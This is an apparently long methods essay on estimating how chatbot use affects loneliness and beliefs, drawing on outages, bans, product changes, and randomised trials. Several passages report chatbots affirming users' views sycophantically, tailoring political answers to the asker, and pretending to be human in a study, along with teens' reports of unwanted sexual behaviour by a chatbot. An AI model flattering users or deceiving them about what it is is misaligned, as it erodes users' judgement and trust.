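### When ChatGPT goes down

Outages change what people get done. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines US stock trading during ChatGPT outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that eight outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and that trading volume was roughly 10% lower during them. The decline began only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place trades.

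More recent evidence comes from a registry of AI outages between January 2025 and October 2026. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted 175 disruptions of OpenAI's developer services that lasted between one and 24 hours, totaling 887 hours. Wu compared disruptions at AI providers with public records of new trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses releasing a new program fell to 0.67 of its usual level (interval 0.49 to 0.92). The number was back to its usual level or higher by the third day.

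Wu also looked at things that an AI outage shouldn't affect. Programs already running kept trading at 0.99 of their normal rate, and the number of addresses releasing contracts of all kinds, mostly unrelated to trading, did not fall. This makes a wider internet failure a less likely explanation for the result. A study of loneliness could similarly check, for example, whether people who never use chatbots also felt different on the evening of an outage.

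The timing of outages is not entirely random. Among disruptions with a stated cause, Wu attributes 19% to overloaded capacity and 27% to upstream cloud services. Overload happens when many people try to use the chatbot at once, perhaps because of an event that also affects their mood, and a cloud failure can take down games and messaging apps at the same time. Researchers could exclude these outages if they could identify them, but 95% of companies' status reports give no cause.

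The bigger obstacle is exclusion, because losing access may itself upset users. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that, in the randomised study by OpenAI and MIT, the top tenth of users by time spent were almost three times as likely as the bottom tenth to feel distress if ChatGPT was unavailable. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a study of Reddit discussions about the December 2024 outage, found both emotional attachment and practical reliance in people's reactions.

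If an outage annoys people, even a small resulting rise in distress can reverse the sign of the estimated effect of chatting. Suppose that chatting in the evening raises distress by 0.10 standard deviations, and that an outage lowers the share of people who chat from 30% to 25%, because most switch to Claude or Gemini. The drop in chatting should lower average distress by 0.005 standard deviations. But if annoyance at the outage raises average distress by 0.01, distress rises by 0.005 overall. The Wald estimate is then 0.005 / (−0.05), or −0.10, which wrongly implies that chatting lowers distress by 0.10 standard deviations.

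Even a perfect study of outages would measure only the effect of an evening without a chatbot, so it could not show whether a year of nightly use had weakened someone's friendships.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's government banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users there until 28 April. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study software developers, comparing Italians on the coding site GitHub with French and Portuguese users before, during and after it. Four weeks is long enough for people to change how they spend their time. Easter, which might well affect loneliness, fell within the ban in all three countries.

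Studies of work suggest that the ban did reduce use, at least briefly. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate. The ban's negative effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-generated, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but short-lived fall in programmers' output, and concluded that Italians had found ways round the block. It also tracked Italians' use of Tor, software that hides where a person is connecting from.

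*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), however, found that in one group of GitHub users, the chance of producing any output was about 10% higher in the two business days after the ban. If losing ChatGPT slowed some programmers and freed others from a distraction, the average effect depends on who is in the sample. Effects on mood could differ between people in the same way.

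The ban would be far too weak an instrument for studying loneliness in the general population. If 5% of Italian adults were heavy users and half of them got round the block, the ban reduced heavy use by 2.5 percentage points. By the rule given earlier, a survey would need about five million people to detect an effect of 0.10. Surveying only people who were already heavy users would cut this to about 12,500, but the survey would have had to start before anybody knew that a ban was coming. The ban may also have led some curious Italians to try ChatGPT for the first time, through a foreign connection.

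The compliers would be people who used ChatGPT heavily when it was four months old and stopped when it was blocked. Few of them can have relied on it for company, because people who did had a strong reason to get around the block.

### Losing a companion and having had one

Companion apps have had more dramatic interruptions, and it is easy to find users who were distressed afterwards. Their distress doesn't show whether companionship had helped or harmed them, just as a headache after suddenly giving up coffee doesn't show whether coffee had been good or bad for someone.

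The example below gives invented loneliness scores for two people who both currently score 5. Kim's companion has been making her less lonely, and Lee-Ann's has been making her lonelier.

| | If she had never had a companion | With her companion | Just after losing it | A year after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Lee-Ann | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The effect of having a companion is the second column minus the first, which is −1 for Kim and +1 for Lee-Ann. A study of the first two weeks after a shutdown compares the third column with the second and finds a rise of two points for both. Only the last column shows the difference between them, and only if the grief has passed and any friendships the companion displaced have had time to recover.

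### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 is the best-studied interruption. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, which left no unaffected users to compare with. A change confined to Italy might have made a reasonable natural experiment.

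De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. After the update, the number of posts rose from 93 a day to 374. Negative posts had been about as common as positive ones, but now outnumbered them by more than two to one. Posts that mentioned mental health problems, identified using a dictionary of phrases like "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%).

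The team made two comparisons to rule out ordinary fluctuations. The share of negative posts rose by 12 percentage points more than it had around the same date in 2022, and by 15 points more than it did after a harmless update in June 2023. The removal almost certainly caused the reaction. But the forum's membership may have changed, since people may post only when something has gone wrong. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation.

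In a follow-up experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those whose imagined companion had turned cold rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those whose companion had not changed. The option to restore the old companion lowered the rating from 51 to 39. Random assignment makes this good evidence about how people expect to react to a loss.

Neither study estimates the effect of using Replika. The Reddit data contain no measure of use, so a first stage can't be estimated, and it isn't clear whether use rose or fell. Some users presumably left, while others posted about ways round the filter. The exclusion restriction also fails badly, because the rejection itself hurt users, whose companions had flirted with them a day earlier and now said "let's change the subject".

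### Nineteen interruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of analysis to many events. The researchers found 30 interruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, and had enough Reddit data to analyse 19 of the interruptions, with about 7.1 million posts and comments. For each event, they estimated the trend over the previous 90 days, a jump on the day and a change of slope over the next two weeks. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to help account for changes unrelated to companions.

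In an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% (interval 0.3% to 21%). Suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but its interval includes a small decrease. Loneliness and depression showed no clear average change. These averages may be too high, because the team generally included only events with a record of users reacting badly, except when a companion disappeared altogether.

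Loneliness did rise more when the company gave users no help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations. The odds of a lonely post rose by 49% more in these events than in others. This gap shrank by about 4% a day, fast enough to close in ten or eleven days. Such a quick recovery looks like a reaction to the loss, because extra loneliness caused by a change in people's social lives should have lasted longer.

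Do and colleagues describe their results as changes in what communities express in public and don't claim to measure the effect of use. Putting their figures into the Wald formula would mean dividing a rise in distress by a fall in access. The result would be negative, so companions would appear to protect people from distress. Lee-Ann's and Kim's scores would contribute to that conclusion in the same way.

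### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company temporarily restored the old model for paying users after a backlash, and later announced that developers' access would end in February 2026. Because nobody lost access to ChatGPT itself, the event is better suited to studying the effect of one model's manner than the effect of hours of use.

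Some people who objected felt strongly, including a user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) who wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the campaign's posts into themes, including complaints about the notice period and the pace of retirement. Anger at a company for handling an event badly is another way the event can affect people's mood without changing their chatbot use.

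Paying users got GPT-4o back and others did not. Comparing the two groups would reintroduce the selection into use that an instrument is supposed to remove, since people pay for a chatbot partly because they are attached to it.

### Two cut-offs

Some product changes apply only to users above or below a cutoff, and users just either side of it should be nearly alike. On 25 November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after first limiting them to two hours a day. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access to these conversations, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. Turning 18 changes other things too, but researchers could account for this by subtracting the gap in outcomes between the two ages before November from the gap after the ban.

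This is probably the most promising event so far, although no study seems to have used it to estimate effects on loneliness. The first stage would be weaker than the rule suggests. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes how easily young people could sign up with a false age, so Character.AI's records would count some 15-year-olds as adults. A survey would have to ask for real ages and about use of other chatbots, since a teenager who moved to a different app has not stopped using chatbots.

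A more awkward problem is that 17-year-olds regain access when they turn 18. Someone a month short of their birthday lost open-ended chat for only a month, which is hardly enough time for any grief to pass. Studying a longer loss requires a wider age gap, which makes the comparison less fair. To study a loss of a year, researchers would have to compare people who had just turned 17 with people who had just turned 18, many of whom had left school.

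The local effect would also combine different kinds of use, because the limit ended them together. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) wrote that many teenagers turn to these apps for comfort and creativity, and others described unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot.

Luka accidentally created a second cut-off on 24 March 2023, when it let Replika users who had signed up before 1 February restore their old companions, including erotic role-play. People who joined around 1 February could not have known that the date would matter, so those who joined on 31 January should closely resemble those who joined a day or two later. But all of them had barely used their companions before the February change, and many must have left by late March. Only Luka has the account dates, and the comparison would show just the effect of one feature on newcomers.

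### Features, prices and A/B tests

Companies sometimes release a feature in one country before another, much as Facebook opened to some colleges before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied the petition site Change.org, which released an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before Australia. The tool changed how people wrote petitions but did not make the petitions more successful.

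The team measured the effect of having access to the tool, not of using it, so its estimate is a reduced form like the Facebook one. With so few countries, a local event can also distort the result. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, less than two weeks into the comparison, which may well have affected petitions. The team got consistent results when it replaced Australia with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places. If a companion app released a feature this way, researchers could use the release to study loneliness, provided somebody was already surveying the app's users in each country.

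Price changes would affect use for longer than an outage, but companies usually raise prices for everyone at once. Where prices differ between countries, whatever caused the difference may also affect users directly. If a currency loses value, for example, a subscription priced in dollars becomes more expensive, but people also become poorer and more worried. A price rise would change use mainly among people who can barely afford the app. It would have no effect on Replika users who had already paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription.

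The best instruments are probably companies' own A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of its product and compares what they do. Random assignment guarantees independence, and a large service can easily include the 78,000 people that a 20-point first stage requires. Exclusion depends on what differs between the versions. A more flattering chatbot may get people to talk longer, but it also changes what they hear in each conversation, which would mix the effect of flattery with the effect of time. A higher daily message limit or fewer reminder notifications would come closer to changing only the amount of use.

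Testing several features gives a partial check on exclusion. Suppose one feature raises heavy use by 20 percentage points and loneliness by 0.02, and another raises heavy use by 10 points and loneliness by 0.03. Dividing the change in loneliness by the change in heavy use gives estimated effects of 0.10 and 0.30. Either one of the features affects loneliness by another route, or the two changed the habits of different kinds of people. If ten different features all gave about 0.10, the agreement would be hard to explain except as an effect of use.

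The companies' logs already contain the first stage of every such test, but not the outcome. OpenAI could add a question about loneliness to a pop-up survey like its earlier one, ask users in both halves of a test, and check that the feature had not changed who was willing to answer.

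## What randomised experiments show, and how observational methods compare

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people at random to use the chatbot or not. A recent divorce, a cheerful temperament or a trait that no survey has measured can't affect the assignment, so the groups start out alike on average. Without the chatbot, their outcomes would differ only by chance.

In the invented population where chatbots do nothing, selection into use produced a gap in loneliness of 27 percentage points. If a researcher had instead tossed a coin to decide whether each of those 10,000 people used a chatbot, and they had all complied, the gap from chance alone would usually have been less than one point.

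Random assignment protects only the comparison between the assigned groups. If researchers randomly assign people to speak or type, and then compare those who spoke for a long time with those who spoke briefly, the second comparison has all the problems of a survey because participants chose how long to speak.

### A survey inside a trial

The trial by MIT and OpenAI contains both randomised and observational comparisons. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The team randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

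The assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes. But people who used the chatbot more fared worse, whichever condition they were in. Press reports focused on this second finding, which is observational even though it comes from a randomised trial. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so a break-up during the month, for example, could have increased both use and loneliness.

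Use was also low, averaging a little over five minutes a day per participant, or about two and a half hours over the month. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. Two and a half hours of conversation would probably not do much damage to anyone's friendships, so selection seems the more likely explanation for most of the association.

Every group in this trial used a chatbot, so the trial can compare voice with text but can't compare either with using no chatbot. Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but regression to the mean or the experience of being in a study could have caused that.

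### Two weeks without AI

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The control group gave up AI assistants for one day to make the two groups' experience of the study more alike, so that fewer people would guess what the researchers hoped to find or leave on learning their assignment.

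The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, of two weeks off compared with one day off. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published p-values.

| Outcome | Effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
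| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.11 |
| Emotional state two weeks afterwards | +0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. A person of average loneliness would go from being lonelier than 50% of people to being lonelier than 46%. Emotional state did not change significantly during the two weeks either. The interval for the follow-up includes an improvement as large as the one in loneliness, so the study doesn't show that stopping reduces loneliness without improving mood.

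Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of these people, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so they were not giving up a companion. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a broader version of the displacement hypothesis, in which ChatGPT replaces the colleagues or relatives people would otherwise have asked for help. Some participants described this, such as asking family members for recipes. But only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

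The team also tested whether extra time with people explained the fall in loneliness. An exploratory analysis attributed a reduction of 0.025 standard deviations to more time socialising and 0.054 to more satisfying contact, in separate models. Like the MIT and OpenAI trial's analysis of minutes of use, this analysis is not protected by randomisation. Participants were randomly assigned to give up AI, but not to socialise more, and people who were feeling less lonely for other reasons may have gone out more.

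The same caution applies to who benefited. People with older ChatGPT accounts had larger reductions in loneliness (by 0.109 for each standard deviation of account age), while people who spent more minutes a day on AI did not (0.002). If minutes of use caused loneliness, we would expect the heaviest users to gain most from stopping. However, the estimate for minutes has a margin of error of about ±0.09, nearly as large as the average effect, and participants reported their own minutes. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to how long they have used ChatGPT.

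### When participants don't comply

Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey of the intervention, 49 had used AI when they weren't supposed to. The main analysis keeps them in their randomly assigned group. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of being asked and paid to stop using AI, which is smaller than the effect of stopping if some people keep using it.

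Leaving out the 49 people who gave in would reintroduce selection. Suppose that two weeks off has no effect, and that those who gave in were half a standard deviation lonelier than the rest of their group. Without them, the two-week group would average 0.09 standard deviations less loneliness than the control group, which is almost exactly the difference the study found. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would help only to the extent that it accounted for why people gave in.

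Researchers can use random assignment as an instrument to estimate the effect on compliers while keeping the randomised groups intact. Dividing the effect of assignment by the share of the two-week group that complied gives −0.099 / 0.81, or about −0.12. This assumes that assignment had no effect on the other 19%, which is too strict here because a single message counted as a violation. Someone who gave in on day 12 had still gone 11 days without AI. The extension and the account checks would also have missed anyone who used Gemini on a phone and didn't admit it. If that was common, the effect of actually stopping could be larger than 0.12.

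### How solid is the result?

Unusually, dropout was higher in the group with the easier task. In the control group, 26% of people did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Payment is a likely reason, since people earned an extra $80 for complying with two weeks off and $5.71 for complying with one day off.

If nobody left because of the two weeks themselves, about 36 of the 263 people who finished in the two-week group would have dropped out had they been in the control group. These 36 could account for the whole effect only if their loneliness fell by about 0.7 standard deviations more than the control group's, while the other 227 people gained nothing. That would be a large difference after two weeks, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the entire result, though it could easily explain part of it.

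The published analysis also differs from the plan the team filed in advance (its preregistration). The team had planned to compare loneliness at the end of the two weeks, adjusted for loneliness at the start, but the main analysis uses all five surveys and adds demographic traits. As a check, the team ran the planned type of model with weights to correct for dropout, and found effects "similar in magnitude and direction". Removing the demographic traits made little difference. These checks are reassuring about the size of the estimate, but a similar estimate can still fall short of significance when the original p-value is 0.03.

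That p-value of 0.028 is not strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues preregistered separate hypotheses about loneliness and emotional state but did not correct for testing both. A simple correction would double the p-value to 0.056. They chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3. At the precision they achieved, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.05, any significant estimate would therefore have exaggerated it by at least three quarters.

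Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so those who gave up ChatGPT for a fortnight may have reported feeling less lonely because they wanted to believe it was worthwhile. If that alone explained the result, their scores for emotional state and general well-being would probably have improved too, but they did not improve significantly. Being asked about socialising almost every day may also have encouraged participants to socialise more, but both groups got the same questions.

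At follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group did (0.43 standard deviations less). Usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. People who had been paid to quit may have understated their use, but the comparison of records is too imprecise to rule out a real reduction as large as the reported one.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the people most attached to chatbots, because the team recruited only users willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a partner would probably have refused.

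### People who start

Other trials give people a chatbot instead of taking one away. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups complied on about 6.6 days a week. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. The Replika group reported more desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

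This trial, which 155 people completed, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but would usually miss one of 0.10. Its result is evidence against a large change over three weeks, and is compatible with a small harm or a small benefit.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on another result. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, for better or worse (correlation 0.52). But the researchers did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed. Players who saw the word games as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships (0.33), so part of the correlation may arise because some people give high ratings to everything.

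In another trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) assigned 296 first-semester students to two weeks of daily texting with a randomly chosen fellow student, daily texting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a brief journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

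This seems to contradict the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, people chatted with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 on a 100-point scale just before a session and 30.7 just after. A control group that only answered the loneliness questions averaged roughly 36, and the difference of more than five points between this group and the companion users after a session was statistically significant.

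The two results are consistent if the relief is short-lived. Averaged over the week, people in the chatbot group were about as lonely just before a chat as people who never chatted. If each session had left a lasting benefit, the chatbot group should have arrived at later sessions less lonely than the control group. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups. Li's students showed no lasting benefit either.

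Dropout was uneven here as well, at 23% with the chatbot and 14% without, but the results were similar when the analysis included people who had left. In a separate experiment that asked about loneliness only after the conversation, the companion group was also less lonely, averaging 25.6 compared with 36.9 for people given a very limited chatbot. In a third experiment, one session with a caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for an unemotional assistant.

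The same paper shows how researchers can lose the benefit of randomisation by excluding participants after randomly assigning them to conditions. In one condition, a chatbot pretended to be human, and the analysis included only the 37% of participants who believed it. These people may have been more trusting, or in a different mood, than the people in the other conditions, who were not selected in this way.

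Some trials found lasting improvement, but they tested more than a chatbot. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 American students a well-being app for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, slightly faster with the app (p = 0.04, before correction for the many outcomes tested). Depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The app's chatbot encourages people to do things like compliment a friend or have a meaningful conversation, so the benefit may have come from those friends. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

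### One kind of chatbot against another

Larger trials have mostly compared different chatbots, which can show whether a chatbot's manner matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that were more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The team created these versions by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, which let them vary the trait in steps. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

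People assigned to the relationship-seeking versions were sadder each week when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (also by 6 points). Their emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10) were no different from those of people assigned to colder versions. These intervals exclude all but tiny average effects over a month. The comparison is between warm and cold chatbots, so both could still be better or worse than no chatbot.

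The team also randomised the topic. A month of emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than a month of conversations about politics (−0.06). Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. The political group had improved and the emotional group hadn't changed, so they suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed out on a benefit but weren't directly harmed. But, as they acknowledge, people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty. The published figures for the political group are also inconsistent, because the estimate (0.09) is almost at the bottom of its interval (0.08 to 0.25).

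*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the fourth had no assigned AI. People with the affirming AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them.

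If affirmation makes friends seem less satisfying, loneliness might follow later, even in someone who sees friends as often as before, but three weeks is too short to tell. The size of the effect in ordinary use is also uncertain. The neutral AI was unusually neutral, because a second pass by a language model removed any affirming remarks that the first had made, and the topics were situations where affirmation could do damage, such as neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI, but their main findings compare one AI with another.

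### Starting, stopping and years of use

A trial of starting chatbot use, a trial of stopping it and a study of long-term use can produce three different estimates of its effect on the same person. Suppose a man's loneliness score would be 4.0 if he had never used a chatbot, 3.8 after three weeks of use, and 4.6 after two years, because he had gradually stopped calling his friends. If he then gave up the chatbot for two weeks, his score would be 4.5, since friendships take longer than that to repair.

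A trial that gave a hypothetical user the chatbot would show that it reduced his loneliness by 0.2. A deactivation experiment would show that it had been increasing his loneliness by 0.1. Neither would measure the effect of two years of use, which would be 0.6. All three numbers would be correct because they measure different effects.

Experiments that ask people to stop using chatbots can also exaggerate the long-term harm of using them. People may feel refreshed for a while after a break from any habit, or temporarily fill the free time with extra socialising. In the deactivation experiment, the difference between the groups in daily contacts was still widening when the two weeks ended, so its eventual size is unknown. Distress at losing the chatbot, like that of Replika's users, could instead lead an experiment to understate the harm.

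No trial has randomised years of chatbot use, and one may never do so, because people won't follow an instruction to avoid chatbots for that long. The evidence on use over years is therefore observational. In the year-long Character.AI panel, Zhang and colleagues gave the 108 people who had quit by the second survey a score of zero for later engagement. Their analysis therefore mixes the effects of continuing and stopping with each other and with people's reasons for continuing or stopping, although the team got consistent results when they excluded the quitters.

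The observational and experimental results for chatbots are not far apart. The emulated trial found no significant link between frequent AI use and later depression, and the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues found little effect on emotional health. For loneliness, the Reddit comparison estimated Replika's effect at 0.14 to 0.19 standard deviations, and the deactivation experiment estimated ChatGPT's at about 0.10. But the studies covered different people, products and lengths of time, so the similarity could be a coincidence. To test matching or weighting properly, researchers would have to apply the method to the same people as an experiment.

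### Facebook's advertising experiments

Facebook has made such checks possible on a very large scale. When an advertiser runs an experiment on Facebook, the company randomly picks some users who will never see the advertisement. The others may see it, depending on when they log in and which advertisements Facebook's software selects for them. Researchers can therefore calculate the effect on the people who saw the advertisement as they would in a trial with imperfect compliance.

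Researchers can then set aside the control group and treat the remaining data as observational. They compare eligible people who saw the advertisement with eligible people who didn't, using matching, weighting or regression to make the two groups alike. They can then compare the result with the experimental estimate to see how far off it is.

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, compared observational estimates with the results of 15 randomised advertising experiments, using 500 million observations of users. The observational methods usually overestimated the effect of the advertisements, but sometimes underestimated it. In half of the experiments, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three with every method.

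To see whether more data would help, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, tried again with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. They tested propensity score matching within strata, the method used in the Reddit study, and double machine learning. Double machine learning uses one flexible model to predict who sees the advertisement and another to predict the outcome, then looks for a relationship between the parts that the models could not predict. The table gives the median increase that each method attributed to the advertisements.

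| Outcome | Experiment | Propensity score matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

For final steps, matching overstated the median effect about thirteenfold and the better method nearly fivefold. Facebook's software is designed to show advertisements to people who are likely to respond, and it evidently used information about them that the 5,000 features did not capture.

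### One good variable

Observational methods did much better in a different test on the same platform. *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2021) examined whether people share a link because a friend has shared it. Friends have similar interests, so they often share the same links without influencing each other. The study measured the true effect in an experiment with 220 million observations, then compared it with estimates from 677 million observations outside the experiment.

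Without adjustment, the observational estimate was 320% too high, or 4.2 times the true effect. Adjusting for demographic traits barely reduced the bias. Adjusting for how often people had previously shared links from the same website removed 91% of it, which would bring the estimate down to about 1.3 times the true effect. Adding more than 3,700 other past behaviours brought the reduction to over 97% and made the estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

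The advertising studies had more variables than Eckles and Bakshy's study but still failed, so the number of variables can't explain the difference. Past sharing from a website is almost the same behaviour as the outcome, so it captures most of what makes one person more likely than another to share the next link. A person's reasons for buying a particular pair of shoes this week may not appear in the records. Eckles and Bakshy warn that their success may not extend to rare or new behaviours, for which people have little history.

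### What carries over to chatbot logs

The sharing study is encouraging for outcomes that the log records. If OpenAI wanted to know whether a new voice leads people to have more emotional conversations, it could adjust for how many each person had in earlier months, which is an earlier measure of the same behaviour, as past sharing was in the sharing study.

Loneliness is different because chat logs don't record how lonely users were in the past. A company might have thousands of features for each user, including times of day, message lengths and topics, and still be in the same position as the advertising researchers. The closest equivalent to past sharing would be several earlier answers to the same loneliness questionnaire. On this evidence, a researcher with only those answers might do better than one with the complete chat history and no questionnaire, although nobody has tested this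 on chatbot users.

Even a long record of loneliness would miss some recent events. If a woman first opens a companion app an hour after a quarrel, she has no history on the app, and her earlier questionnaires predate the quarrel. Facebook's software may have relied on similarly recent signals. The direction of the error could also differ. Advertising estimates were usually too high because the people who saw advertisements were already likely to buy. Chatbots, however, attract some people who are lonelier than average and others, like the companionship users in Guangzhou, who may have been less lonely to begin with.

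Bias is harder to deal with when the true effect is small. Suppose heavy users of a chatbot are 0.40 standard deviations lonelier than other people, and the chatbot causes 0.10 of that. If adjustment removes 91% of the bias, the estimate will be about 0.13, which is close enough for most purposes. If it removes half, the estimate will be 0.25. With data from millions of users, either estimate would have a very narrow confidence interval, so the interval would not show how much bias remained.

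## Polarised and delusional beliefs

Beliefs are harder to study than loneliness, even though chat logs record them far more often. A user's belief shapes their question, which shapes the chatbot's answer, so the user and chatbot agree in the log whichever of them introduced the belief.

Chatbots' answers can depend heavily on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Each mentioned that identity, then asked the same question. OpenAI's GPT consistently moved towards the user's side. xAI's Grok did so for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT's answers to eight questions shifted to fit political views that it could only have inferred from the user's earlier statements on other topics.

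### One exchange with two histories

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why rent control always makes housing shortages worse. The chatbot gives her four reasons and leaves out the evidence against them. She replies that every city should ban rent control, and the chatbot calls this reasonable. A researcher who reads the log sees her wording get stronger and the chatbot agree at each step.

Perhaps she had no firm opinion and took the word "always" from a headline. The chatbot's four reasons then convinced her, and her second message states an opinion she had just formed. Or perhaps she was already convinced and wanted arguments to use against her brother, so her second message states what she thought all along. The log is the same in both cases, but other observations would differ. The table gives her agreement with a ban on a scale from 0 to 100.

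| | The chatbot moved her | She arrived convinced |
|---|---|---|
| The day before the chat | 50 | 80 |
| Just after the chat | 80 | 80 |
| A month later | 70 | 80 |
| Just after a chat with a model that argues both sides | 55 | 80 |

Asking her a question the day before distinguishes these two histories. It doesn't rule out a third, in which she watched videos against rent control that evening and would have gone from 50 to 80 without the chatbot. Knowing the value in the last row would rule it out, and researchers can estimate the average of that value over many users by randomly assigning each user to one of the two models.

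The score a month later shows whether a change lasts. People may briefly repeat what they have just read. They may also start a chat when they feel unusually strongly about something and calm down afterwards regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

The chatbot and the user can also influence each other. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a user suggests an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot affirms too. In the model, even a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally can become confident in something false.

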